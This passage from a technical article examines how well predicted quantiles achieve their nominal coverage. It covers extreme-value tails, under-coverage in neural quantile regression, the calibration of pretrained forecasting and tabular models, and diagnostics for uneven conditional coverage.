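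Some users need these extreme levels. The daily flow that a river exceeds once in 100 years is the 99.997% quantile. Pasche and Engelke fitted a flood model for the Aare at Bern to records from 1930 to 1958. Those records cover about 10,600 days, so the expected number of days above that quantile is 0.3.

### Heavy tails

Heavy tails alone do not worsen the coverage of a sample quantile. If we replace a normal distribution with a t distribution that has three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the tails become much heavier and the estimated 99% quantile becomes 2.6 times as noisy in minutes. By the ranking argument, however, its coverage varies by the same amount as before.

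The difficulty starts when there are too few cases beyond the quantile and the model has to extrapolate. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, point out that quantile regression, including the kind that uses neural networks, performs well at moderate levels but can have a large bias at extreme ones. The usual alternative is to estimate a moderate quantile u at a level τ₀, such as 90%, and to continue the tail from there with a generalized Pareto distribution, which approximates the tail of most common distributions above a high threshold:

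Q(τ) ≈ u + (σ/γ)·[((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^γ − 1].

Here σ is a scale and γ describes how heavy the tail is. The value of γ is positive for heavy tails, zero for light tails such as the normal distribution's, and negative if the outcome has an upper limit.

Extreme quantiles are sensitive to γ. Between the 90% and 99.9% levels, the quantile rises by 4.6σ if γ is 0 and by 9.9σ if γ is 0.3. If an analyst assumes γ is 0 when it is really 0.3, outcomes will exceed the predicted 99.9% quantile in 0.55% of cases instead of 0.1%. In the model of Pasche and Engelke, a neural network predicts σ and γ from the inputs. Training deep networks to predict extreme quantiles directly, without a formula for the tail, is still an open theoretical problem, according to *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025).

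### Over-coverage, and noise that varies with the inputs

Not every tail gap is a shortfall. The 2021 classifier tables had gaps in both directions, and over-coverage has causes of its own.

A common cause is a wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution. Many networks predict a mean and a standard deviation and use the quantiles of the normal distribution with those parameters. Suppose the network has the right mean for every trip and the right overall standard deviation, but the noise is not normal, or it is larger on long trips than on short ones. The next table gives the coverage for noise with the t distribution from the last example, and for the restaurant's trips of 2, 5 and 8 km when the network predicts a standard deviation of 8.7 minutes for all three distances.

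| Nominal level | Heavy-tailed noise | Noise that varies with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 88.0% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 94.3% | 90.7% |
| 99% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Both columns have over-coverage at the 80% and 90% levels and under-coverage at the 99% level and beyond. They are similar because mixing trips with small and large spreads creates a distribution with heavier tails than a normal one. A few very late deliveries inflate the standard deviation, which makes the moderate quantiles too high but leaves the extreme ones too low. In the heavy-tailed case, the 99.9% quantile is exceeded six times as often as it should be, but an analyst whose table stops at the 90% level would conclude that the model is cautious.

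Training on the pinball loss avoids much of this, because the model can shift each quantile until it covers the right share of the training cases. A learned intercept that is too high can still push the model toward over-coverage, but in the setting of the theorem the errors in the weights always outweigh this effect.

One method meant to remove the bias adds the new case to the training data with a guessed outcome, refits the model, and keeps every guess that the refitted quantile covers. Gibbs and colleagues report that this can over-cover considerably when there are many inputs. A linear quantile fit with d inputs passes exactly through about d + 1 of its data points, which count as covered, so the guess is more often one of those points when there are more inputs.

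Noise that varies with the inputs can also produce plain under-coverage if the model's common spread is too small. The delivery network that predicts a standard deviation of 7 minutes for every trip is an example. At all nine levels, its coverage over all trips is within half a percentage point of what Bai and colleagues' formula gives for a correctly specified linear model with ten training cases per input, so it would take a test set of many thousands of deliveries to tell the two tables apart. Ten times as much training data would remove most of the gap in the linear model, but none of it in a network that can only predict one spread.

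## How far from nominal are the quantiles of neural networks?

The under-coverage theorem applies to linear models, but in the same 2021 study Bai and colleagues also trained neural networks on real data. The networks' largest coverage gaps were more than ten times those of a linear model on the same dataset. The older evidence comes from networks like these, trained from scratch on one dataset. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from large models pretrained on many datasets, and most of these models come closer to nominal coverage.

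### Networks trained on a single dataset

Bai and colleagues predicted the 90% quantile on six public datasets. Community contains crime rates, Bike contains bicycle rentals, Star comes from a study of school classes in Tennessee, and the three MEPS datasets are editions of a US survey of medical spending. They compared a linear model with networks that had two hidden layers of 64 or 512 units. They also trained only the last layer of a 512-unit network, keeping its hidden layers frozen. The table gives the average test coverage over eight seeds.

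| Dataset | Inputs | Training cases | Linear | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 512, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| Star | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Bike | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| MEPS 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| MEPS 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% | 89.6% |
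| MEPS 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

On Community, 37% of new outcomes exceeded the wide network's 90% quantile, 3.7 times the nominal rate. Chance cannot explain this gap, because the measured coverage of a perfect quantile would have a standard error of 1.5 points on test sets of about 400 cases, and the wide network's coverage varied by only 2.9 points between seeds.

The four models rank in almost the same order on every dataset, and Bai and colleagues conclude that under-coverage grows with capacity, the range of functions a model can fit. On the Community dataset, the narrow network has about 10,700 weights, or roughly 7 per training case, and the wide one has about 315,000, or roughly 200 per case. Networks with this many weights can fit much of the noise in their training outcomes, and the resulting errors on new cases reduce coverage.

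More data helps, but sample size does not explain all the differences between datasets. The wide network's gap was 27 points on Community and 2 points on Bike, which has more than five times as many cases. But the MEPS datasets are larger than Bike and have gaps of 9 to 17 points. They also have 139 inputs, compared with 18 for Bike, and medical spending is probably much harder to predict than bicycle rentals, which leaves more noise to fit.

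The theorem's formula also predicts coverage poorly if the number of weights replaces the number of inputs. The frozen network still trains the 513 weights of its last layer, so with 1,599 cases the formula would give a coverage of 77%, but the network covered 87.9%. For the linear model on Community, the formula gives 87.5%, close to the measured 88.6%.

The table covers only one upper quantile, so it cannot show whether the medians were better. In 2023, Dheur and Ben Taieb measured calibration across the whole range of quantile levels, using the probabilistic calibration error (PCE). Their 57 tabular datasets had between 3 and 3,611 inputs and were capped at 50,000 cases. They compared three kinds of network with the same basic architecture. Two predicted a mixture of normal distributions, one trained on the likelihood of the outcomes and the other on a loss equivalent to averaging the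 pinball loss over all levels. The third took the quantile level as an extra input and returned that quantile.

The PCE was generally high and varied widely between datasets. To test whether chance could explain the likelihood-trained network's high PCE, Dheur and Ben Taieb simulated 10,000 average scores of a perfect model for each dataset. They report a p-value of zero for most datasets, meaning that no simulated score was as high as the real one. They also report that the test rejected calibration on only 11 of the 57 datasets, at the 1% level with a Holm correction (a less strict version of the Bonferroni correction).

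These two statements conflict. The strictest cut-off in the Holm procedure is 0.01/57, or about 0.00018, and a p-value below one in 10,000 is below it. If most p-values were zero, the test should have rejected calibration on most datasets. The safe reading is that the network was miscalibrated on at least 11 datasets and possibly on more than half.

A test can also reject a model whose error is small. The largest datasets have 5,000 test cases, on which a perfect model has a PCE of about half a point, so an error of 1 or 2 points is easy to detect. The PCE also doesn't indicate the direction of the error, so a high value may mean that the predicted spread is too wide, too narrow or in the wrong place.

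### Fourteen pretrained forecasting models

A time series foundation model trains on a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further training (zero-shot forecasting). *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, from November 2026, compares 14 such models on 55 dataset configurations, each a dataset at one sampling frequency. The data come from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark that includes series on energy, traffic, weather, finance, health, sales and cloud computing.

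The models express uncertainty differently. Some predict the parameters of a distribution, some assign probabilities to bins of values, some output quantiles directly, and Sundial generates whole possible futures. To compare them, the evaluation extracts the same nine quantiles (10% to 90%) from each. For every dataset, it pools the forecast steps and computes the PCE. The table gives the average PCE over the 55 configurations.

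| Model | Output | Pooled PCE |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai (five versions) | parameters of a distribution | 4.8 to 5.4 points |
| TiRex | quantiles | 5.0 points |
| Chronos-Bolt (two sizes) | quantiles | 5.1 and 5.2 points |
| TabPFN-TS | probabilities of bins | 6.3 points |
| Chronos-2 | quantiles | 6.4 points |
| TimesFM 2.5 | quantiles | 7.4 points |
| Chronos-T5 (two sizes) | probabilities of bins | 10.2 and 10.4 points |
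| Sundial | generated futures | 14.7 points |

The eight best models lie within about half a point of each other, no more than the standard error of each average across datasets, so their order means little. The type of output does not determine how well a model does. Models that output quantiles range from 5.0 to 7.4 points, and Moirai does as well as the best of them without training on the pinball loss.

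Sundial's 80% interval contained only 40% of outcomes. If outcomes were normally distributed and the interval were centered correctly, it would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain 80% of them. Drawing 500 futures per forecast instead of 100 changed the calibration errors by at most 0.2 points, so the small number of generated futures is not the cause.

Errors grow with the length of the forecast. On the 21 configurations that have short, medium and long versions, the forecasts average 49, 491 and 737 steps, and the pooled error averaged over models is 5.6, 8.5 and 9.7 points, respectively. The error on short forecasts is therefore a poor guide to a model's coverage several hundred steps ahead.

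### Are the pretrained models overconfident?

An average of absolute gaps does not show whether intervals are usually too narrow. Adler and colleagues tested the direction of the gaps separately, using five pretrained models and six datasets. They compared these models with two baselines trained on each dataset, N-BEATS (a neural network for forecasting) and ARIMA. The last column of the table gives the centered calibration error in points, which is positive when the intervals contain too few outcomes.

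| Dataset | PCE, five pretrained models | PCE, N-BEATS | PCE, ARIMA | Centered error, pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2 to 1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 | −2.4 to +0.7 |
| Shop sales, daily | 3.1 to 5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 | −2.6 to +5.1 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.1 to 5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 | −5.0 to +3.4 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8 to 7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 | −6.1 to +10.5 |
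| Crime reports, daily | 1.4 to 3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 | −4.1 to +1.5 |
| US patents, monthly | 15.4 to 25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 | +2.8 to +20.1 |

Adler and colleagues conclude that these models are not systematically over- or underconfident, except on the patent data, where all of them are overconfident. The detailed figures fit this conclusion apart from those for YingLong, which has the most overconfident result on five of the six datasets. For the other four models, excluding the patent data, the centered error is between −6.1 and +0.7 points and 14 of the 20 values are negative, so their intervals are, if anything, slightly too wide.

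Errors on the individual datasets here are mostly smaller than the 5-point averages in the 14-model comparison, but one hard dataset, the patents, raises the average. TiRex averages 5.6 points over all six datasets and 2.9 points without the patents, compared with 5.0 points on the 55 configurations. A typical dataset may therefore have a much smaller error than the average suggests.

Adler and colleagues suggest that these models are not overconfident because they learn by minimising the pinball loss, while models for text and images usually learn from losses that do not target calibration. The loss cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks that Bai and colleagues trained also minimised the pinball loss and under-covered badly. N-BEATS did better with a quantile loss than with a normal distribution on every dataset, but its quantile-loss intervals were still too wide on five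 datasets, and their coverage on the patent data was 32 percentage points below nominal.

The form of the predicted distribution had a clearer effect. Adler and colleagues kept each pretrained network fixed and trained new output layers on top of it. Layers that predicted quantiles, a Student's t distribution or a mixture of distributions had similar calibration errors. Layers that predicted a normal distribution were consistently underconfident, as expected when the real noise has heavy tails.

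The results were different for long forecasts. Many models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once, so they add their own forecasts to the input as if they were observations and continue from there. This autoregressive method makes later forecasts too confident because the input no longer contains the full uncertainty about the earlier steps. All the autoregressive models were overconfident in forecasts of 256 steps.

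How much uncertainty the forecasts retained depended on what the model carried forward from one block of steps to the next. The "branching" method keeps one copy of the series for each quantile level. With blocks of only 16 or 32 steps, the coverage of its intervals was often more than 15 percentage points below nominal on average. Longer blocks reduced this shortfall. The "trajectory" method, which continues 100 randomly sampled paths separately, was better calibrated. TiRex and YingLong can forecast the full length without feeding their forecasts back in, and they showed no significant over- or underconfidence.

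### Pooling many datasets

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues published coverage figures for their model, t0-alpha, that are among the closest to nominal for any of these models. Over all forecast steps in 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, 50.0% of outcomes fell below the predicted median, and coverage was within 1.4 points of nominal at all eleven quantile levels they checked. The 80% interval contained 78.4% of outcomes and the 50% interval contained 47.8%, so both were slightly too narrow.

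These gaps look several times smaller than the 5-point gap of the best models in the 14-model comparison, but the two studies averaged differently. Meyer and colleagues pooled the outcomes of all tasks, so coverage that is too high in one dataset can offset coverage that is too low in another. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measured the gap on each dataset separately before averaging.

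The same cancellation can occur when every task has equal weight. The t0 figures are therefore good evidence that the model has little overall bias towards high or low quantiles. They do not show that its coverage would be within 1.4 points of nominal on a particular new dataset, which is what a company forecasting its own sales needs to know.

Interpolation did not seem to harm coverage. The network outputs only the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles, and the software interpolates the levels between them. The largest pooled gap was 1.1 points for an interpolated level and 1.3 points for a level the network predicts directly.

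### Medians and tails

Nine levels from 10% to 90% leave out the extremes that matter most to a bank or a grid operator. The November 2026 evaluation therefore also included levels down to 1% and up to 99%, using one model for each type of output. This check covered the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows (separate stretches of time to forecast). The table gives the average absolute coverage gap in percentage points. The gaps are larger than in the pooled figures because each forecast step counts separately.

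| Level | Moirai-Base | Chronos-2 | Chronos-T5 (small) | Sundial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| 30% | 8.4 | 10.1 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| 70% | 7.4 | 8.2 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 4.6 | 10.4 | 19.3 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 12.8 |

Sundial best fits the pattern of an accurate median and worse tails, with its smallest gap at the median and its largest at the 10% level. A spread that is too narrow accounts for nearly all of the gap in the lower tail. If outcomes were normal and a forecast had 41% of the correct spread, its 1%, 5% and 10% quantiles would cover 17%, 25% and 30% of outcomes. The gaps would be 16, 20 and 20 points, very close to Sundial's. Such a forecast would have no gap at the median, but Sundial's median is off by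 11.8 points on average, so some of its forecasts are also centered in the wrong place.

About 16% of outcomes fall below Sundial's 1% quantile, and about 14% fall below Chronos-T5's. An alarm set at either quantile, meant to go off once in 100 forecasts, would go off about once in six or seven.

Moirai and Chronos-2 show the opposite pattern when we measure gaps in points, with the largest gaps near the median. But as a percentage of the share of outcomes that should fall above the quantile, Moirai-Base's gap rises from 17% at the median to 42% at the 90% level, 54% at 95% and 90% at 99%. A gap of 0.9 points at the 99% level is therefore large for someone who needs that quantile.

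Sampling error accounts for some of these gaps. Most of the 42 configurations have at least 200 forecast windows. With 200 independent windows, the measured coverage of a perfect median would differ from 50% by 2.8 points on average, and that of a perfect 1% quantile would differ from 1% by about 0.5 points. The median gaps of Moirai and Chronos-2 are more than three times what chance would produce, but their 1-point gap at the 1% level is only about twice what chance would produce. The extreme quantiles of these two models may be better than the relative figures suggest, but checking this would take many more windows.

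Adler and colleagues also examined the tails, but only at the 10% and 90% levels. Their results split in a similar way. Models without a systematic bias had smaller errors at these levels than over all nine levels, while models that were overconfident overall were even more overconfident in the tails.

Some tail failures come from the software around a model. When a user asks t0-alpha for a level outside the 10% to 90% range, the released package returns the nearest quantile the network predicts. Over the 97 tasks, the supposed 1% quantile covered 10.9% of outcomes and the supposed 99% quantile covered 89.3%, so outcomes exceeded the latter nearly eleven times as often as they should.

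Meyer and colleagues tested a repair that requires no training. It continues each tail as an exponential curve through the two outermost predicted quantiles. On the upper side, the 99% quantile becomes

q₉₉ = q₉₀ + (q₉₀ − q₇₅) · ln(10) / ln(2.5),

which adds about 2.5 times the distance between the 75% and 90% quantiles. With this change, the 1% quantile covered 1.6% of outcomes and the 99% quantile covered 98.4%. For the restaurant's 8 km trips, with their normal distribution, the formula gives 72 minutes instead of the true 67, which would cover 99.7% of deliveries. That the real coverage fell on the low side suggests that the benchmark's outcomes have heavier tails than the exponential curve, or that the inner quantiles are too close together.

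They also compared several models on 12 of the tasks. The table shows the average coverage when a user requests each level.

| Model | 1% | 5% | 95% | 99% | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | 9.1% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | 0.8% | 3.8% | 93.7% | 97.6% | 79.8% |
| TiRex | 9.9% | 9.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 79.4% |
| Toto (original version) | 1.3% | 4.8% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 78.3% |
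| Chronos-2 | 0.9% | 7.2% | 94.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |

TiRex has the same restriction as the released t0 package. Chronos-2 learns 21 quantile levels, including 1% and 99%, and these outermost quantiles are among the best in the table. Its moderate quantiles are worse. The 10% quantile covers 15.8% of outcomes, and the 80% interval contains less than 75%. This is strong evidence against a general rule that tails are poor. An analyst who checked only the 1% and 99% levels would have missed the model's main problem.

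Even so, 98.4% coverage at the 99% level means 1.6 times as many exceedances as promised, and 97.6% means 2.4 times as many.

### Pretrained models for tables

Tabular foundation models apply the forecasting models' approach to tables instead of time series. The user supplies the training cases together with the new cases, and the network predicts the missing outcomes in one go without adjusting its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable these predictions are on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets.

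For regression, seven of the models provide full predictive distributions, including TabICLv2 and four versions of TabPFN. Zhao and colleagues sampled at most 10,000 cases from each dataset, used about half for training and half for testing, and repeated this five times. They built 90% intervals from the predicted distributions without any correction afterwards.

These intervals were narrow and typically covered close to 90% of outcomes. All seven models had better average ranks than every conventional method on the four calibration measures. Among the conventional methods, RealMLP, a neural network trained separately on each dataset, covered too few outcomes. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, covered far too few even though its intervals were the widest. BART, a Bayesian method that also uses trees, covered too many, with much wider intervals than those of the pretrained models.

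The same conclusions held for 80%, 85% and 95% intervals. This is some evidence against a sharp decline towards the tails, but a 95% interval reaches only the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, and opposite errors at an interval's two ends can cancel out.

Zhao and colleagues summarise each model by its median over the 81 datasets, so "close to 90%" describes a typical dataset, and a model could still fail seriously on a minority of them. They also measured coverage in the worst slab of each dataset, a slice of cases whose inputs lie in a similar range. It was lower than overall coverage for every method, but only slightly for the newest TabPFN, TabICLv2 and a model called Causilo.

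It is hard to tell in advance on which datasets coverage will be poor. Zhao and colleagues described each training set with 59 features, such as its size, the shape of the outcome distribution and the strength of the link between inputs and outcome. These features helped to predict how accurate the models would be on a new dataset, but did little to predict coverage errors. The pretrained model with the best coverage also varied considerably between datasets. Coverage therefore needs to be checked on each dataset, even when the model is accurate there.

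### What pretraining may change

The amount of data per weight is the most obvious difference. The wide network on Community had 200 weights for each training case. The training collections for t0-alpha contain about 150 billion time steps to predict, many of them synthetic, or roughly 1,500 for each weight. Neighbouring time steps are far from independent, but t0-alpha still has several hundred thousand times more data per weight, so a pretrained model has much less opportunity to memorise noise.

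Pretraining also changes which outcomes the loss measures. In the earlier example, the 90% quantile of ten recorded deliveries covers only 82% of new deliveries on average. An ordinary quantile regression computes its loss on those same ten deliveries, so a higher value would not reduce the loss. Now suppose a network sees ten deliveries from each of a million restaurants, and the loss depends on an eleventh that was not in the input. If the network quoted the second-longest of the ten times, too many deliveries would be late, and the pinball loss would push it towards a higher quote. For similar restaurants, the longest of the ten times covers 10/11, or 91%, of new deliveries, so the network would learn to quote something close to it.

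In this way, a pretrained network can learn to allow for its own uncertainty about a small dataset, which a model fitted only to that dataset cannot learn from its training loss. This would explain why the pretrained tabular models avoid the under-coverage of RealMLP and why most of the forecasting models are close to nominal. However, none of these studies trained the same architecture with and without pretraining, so other differences between the models could also be responsible.

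The argument depends on new data resembling the pretraining data. If the million restaurants all deliver in quiet towns, the network will learn the wrong margin for a restaurant in a congested city, and adding another million restaurants in quiet towns will not help. The patent data may be such a case. Adler and colleagues asked for forecasts of up to 64 months from at most 128 months of history, and every pretrained model had a PCE above 15 points.

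Chronos-T5 and Sundial show that pretraining is not enough to bring coverage close to nominal, even on a standard benchmark. Both learned from large collections of series without the pinball loss. Chronos-T5 learns to predict the bin that contains the next value, and Sundial learns to turn random noise into plausible futures. But Moirai does not use the pinball loss either, TabPFN-TS also predicts bins, and both have much smaller errors. Sundial is the only model in the comparison that generates whole futures, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that approach from the effects of Sundial's data and training.

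## Can coverage match the nominal level while the quantiles are wrong?

Yes, a model can match the nominal level without learning anything from its inputs. Suppose a forecaster ignores its inputs and always predicts the 90% quantile of all past outcomes. With plenty of data and no drift, 90% of new outcomes fall at or below that number. The same holds for every other level, so this forecaster would beat most of the pretrained models on pooled coverage.

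### Two routes, one quote

Suppose the restaurant's orders split equally between two routes, both averaging 30 minutes. Delivery times on each route are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes on the quiet route and 12 minutes on the route over a busy bridge. The true 90% quantiles are 35.1 minutes for the quiet route and 45.4 minutes for the bridge route.

A model that ignores the route gives the same 40.3-minute quote for every order. This covers 99.5% of deliveries on the quiet route and 80.5% on the bridge route, which averages to exactly 90%. Bridge customers get a late order almost one time in five instead of one in ten, while quiet-route customers get a quote five minutes longer than 90% coverage requires. The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) over all orders is still zero, and the PIT histogram is flat.

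The next table compares this model with the true quantiles and with a network that uses the route but predicts 80% of the correct spread on each route.

| | Ignores the route | True quantiles | Knows the route, spread 20% too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 90% quantile, quiet route | 99.5% | 90% | 84.7% |
| Coverage of the 90% quantile, bridge route | 80.5% | 90% | 84.7% |
| Coverage of the 90% quantile, all orders | 90% | 90% | 84.7% |
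| Average width of the 80% interval | 20.6 min | 20.5 min | 16.4 min |
| Average pinball loss at the 90% level | 1.68 | 1.40 | 1.46 |

### Width and pinball loss

Coverage is usually paired with sharpness, meaning how narrow the predicted distributions are. Among models with the right coverage, the one with narrower intervals is generally more informative. For the restaurant's trips of 2, 5 and 8 km, a model that ignores distance has an 80% interval from 15.9 to 47.5 minutes. That interval is 31.6 minutes wide, while the true quantiles give an average width of 21.8 minutes, so comparing the widths shows that the model's quantiles are wrong.

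Average width does not reveal the problem in the two-route example. Both routes are centred on 30 minutes, so the model that ignores the route has intervals that are too wide on one route and too narrow on the other. These errors nearly cancel, so its average width is close to that of the true intervals. Average width measures how much uncertainty a model predicts overall, not whether it predicts it for the right cases.

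The pinball loss does detect this error. It is 20% higher for the model that ignores the route than for the true quantiles, which have the lowest expected loss of all functions of the inputs. But a loss of 1.68 means little by itself, because on real data nobody knows the lowest achievable value. It is useful to compare a network's loss with that of the input-ignoring model, which can be computed from the training outcomes. A network whose loss is no lower has learned nothing useful about that quantile.

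However, the loss can't replace the coverage check. In the table, the network with the narrow spread has a lower loss than the model that ignores the route, although its coverage is 5 points too low on both routes. The wrong spread raises its loss slightly, but using the route lowers it by more.

Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2021). For any finite dataset and any model whose coverage on it is exactly nominal at every level, there is another model with lower pinball loss at every level but worse coverage on the same data. If no two cases share the same inputs, one such model predicts each recorded outcome at all levels, so its loss is zero and its coverage is 100% at every level.

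The proposition concerns a fixed dataset. In expectation over new cases, the true quantiles have both the lowest loss and the right coverage, so the two criteria conflict only when used to compare imperfect models. But every trained network is imperfect, and the conflict appears during training. Chung and colleagues trained a network with the pinball loss on simulated data, using a validation set to decide when to stop. Until that point, the test loss kept falling while test calibration got worse, and the predicted spread ended up narrower than the true noise. They argue that the pinball loss strikes an arbitrary balance between calibration and sharpness, and that highly flexible models shift that balance towards sharpness.

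### Coverage within groups

Measuring coverage separately in groups of test cases shows directly where a model goes wrong, which width and loss do not. Boruah did this on five datasets, four on properties of materials and one on California house values. She sorted the cases into quarters by predicted value, with boundaries taken from the training data.

One of her methods predicts a different centre for each case but gives every interval the same width, chosen on held-out data to cover 90% of outcomes. This makes it a real-data version of the model that ignores the route.

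| Dataset | Cases | All test cases | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue strength of steel | 437 | 91.2% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 97.2% | 73.5% |
| Strength of concrete | 1,030 | 90.2% | 96.4% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 82.7% |
| Band gap | 4,604 | 90.2% | 99.3% | 97.0% | 86.6% | 77.7% |
| House values | 20,640 | 90.0% | 98.1% | 94.6% | 87.9% | 79.2% |
| Superconductor temperature | 21,263 | 90.1% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 77.8% | 84.1% |

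The overall coverage looks satisfactory, but an engineer who chooses a steel for its high predicted strength depends on the coverage in the last column, where more than a quarter of outcomes fall outside the interval.

Checking coverage by group misses errors that cancel out within every group. If the restaurant compared weekdays, and every day had the same mix of routes, the model that ignores the route would pass. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, show how easily a check can miss such errors when nobody knows which input matters. They simulated outcomes with eight inputs, only one of which affects the spread, and built 90% intervals of constant width. The true coverage of these intervals works out to nearly 100% in the middle of that input's range and about 66% at its ends.

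A common automatic check clusters the cases on all their inputs and averages the absolute coverage gaps over the clusters. On 1,500 test cases, the average gap was 1.6 points for the constant-width intervals and 1.4 points for the true conditional quantiles. The check barely distinguished the two because each cluster mixed cases from the whole range of the one input that mattered.

Groups can also be too coarse to reveal poor coverage. One of Boruah's methods chooses a separate interval width for each quarter of the predicted values. On the superconductor data, its coverage was between 89.9% and 90.4% in every quarter. But within each quarter, the method uses one width for cases with different spreads. When she divided the predicted values into eighths, the worst eighth fell short by more than chance would plausibly explain in all 50 random splits of the data. With quarters, the worst group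 fell short by that standard in 24% of splits.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

The lowest measured coverage among the groups is biased downward, because group coverages are noisy and the lowest one reflects bad luck as well as real failure.

Each test set in the steel data has 88 cases, or about 22 per quarter, so with true coverage of 90% the standard error for one quarter is 6.4 points. The lowest of four such estimates is on average about one standard error below the true value, so a method with perfectly even coverage would seem to fall short by 6 or 7 points in its worst quarter. Boruah simulated this for each method, using the actual group sizes, and found an expected shortfall of 6.1 to 9.6 points on the steel data and about 1 point on the two largest datasets.

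The bias is worse when a computer searches for the group. Worst-slab coverage, which Zhao and colleagues reported for pretrained tabular models, works as follows:

1. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs.
2. For each direction, project every test case onto it and consider all ranges of the projection that contain at least a chosen share of the cases. Each range is a slab.
3. Report the lowest coverage found in any slab.

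In the simulation by Braun and colleagues, the true conditional quantiles have 90% coverage for every input, but their measured worst-slab coverage on 1,500 test cases was 79.0%. The constant-width intervals scored 74.0%. Someone who saw only the 79.0% would wrongly conclude that the true quantiles were failing. The measure was still biased with 50,000 cases.

Splitting the test data removes this bias. The analyst searches for the worst slab on one part and measures its coverage on the other. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) calls this the unbiased version. Each step then has fewer cases, so the search may miss the true worst slab. Boruah instead kept all the test cases and subtracted the shortfall expected by chance.

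Her correction changed two conclusions of her earlier study, which had used only the steel data. Both conclusions were about forms of conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to adjust intervals so that their marginal coverage is right.

- Conformalized quantile regression moves both ends of an interval by one constant. The earlier study had called it a failure, because it covered only 81.6% of outcomes in the highest quarter. In the new one, about half of its worst-quarter shortfall on the steel data was what chance would produce. The shortfall went beyond the 95th percentile of the chance distribution in only 24% of splits. It did so in most splits on just one dataset, the band gaps, where 53% of the outcomes are exactly zero and the constant came out as zero every time.
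- Normalized conformal prediction scales each interval by a prediction of how large the error will be. The earlier study had counted it as a success, but on three of the five datasets its shortfall was beyond the same threshold in most splits.

The first reversal is weaker than it sounds because a single split with 22 cases per quarter has little power, so a real shortfall will often look like chance. The average over 50 splits is more informative. Conformalized quantile regression covered 79.7% of outcomes in the highest quarter of the steel data and 91.7% overall. That quarter holds only about 110 different steels, but even if each counted only once, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, and the gap is more than four times that. The steel data therefore suggest uneven coverage. They cannot support the earlier study's explanation that one constant cannot repair errors that differ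 between regions, because the method did much better on the two largest datasets.

Boruah also tested the quantile models, which were boosted decision trees rather than neural networks, without any correction. Their 90% intervals again covered too few outcomes, 77.0% on the steel data and 78.2% on the concrete data, the two smallest datasets. On the steel data, coverage was about 67% in both the lowest and highest quarters and between 86% and 89% in the two middle quarters.

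For such a model, the measured shortfall depends on the reference. On the steel data, the shortfall of the worst quarter was 19.8 points more than chance would produce when measured against the promised 90%, and 6.5 points more when measured against the model's own overall coverage of 77%. Only the 6.5 points are evidence that coverage is uneven, since the rest is a general shortfall that any coverage table would show.

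### Asking a classifier to find the misses

Braun and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require dividing the test cases into groups. They label each test case by whether the interval covered its outcome, and train a classifier to predict that label from the inputs. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting a 90% chance of coverage. If a classifier does better on cases it was not trained on, that is evidence that coverage varies with the input.

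In the simplest version, the classifier predicts only whether coverage at each input is above or below 90%. If it predicts "above", the score rises by 0.1 for a covered outcome and falls by 0.9 for a miss, and if it predicts "below", the signs are reversed. For the model that ignores the route, a good classifier would predict "above" on the quiet route and "below" on the bridge route. The average score would be 99.5 − 90 = 9.5 points on the quiet route and 90 − 80.5 = 9.5 points on the bridge route, which is the average absolute gap between conditional coverage and 90%.

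In the simulation with eight inputs, the method estimated an average gap of 9.1 points for the constant-width intervals, while the true value was 9.8. For the true quantiles, it estimated −0.5 points, which is within noise of zero.

A weak classifier gives a lower score, so in expectation the method can understate the problem but not exaggerate it. Braun and colleagues ran several classifiers on eight large public datasets and compared each one's score with the highest score any of them found. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, reached 69% of the highest score on average, while the clustering approach reached 34%. A score near zero therefore means only that this classifier, with these inputs, found no pattern.

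### Checks that use the forecasts themselves

A forecasting model may take hundreds of past values as input, which are awkward to group or feed to a classifier. Two other checks use only the predictions.

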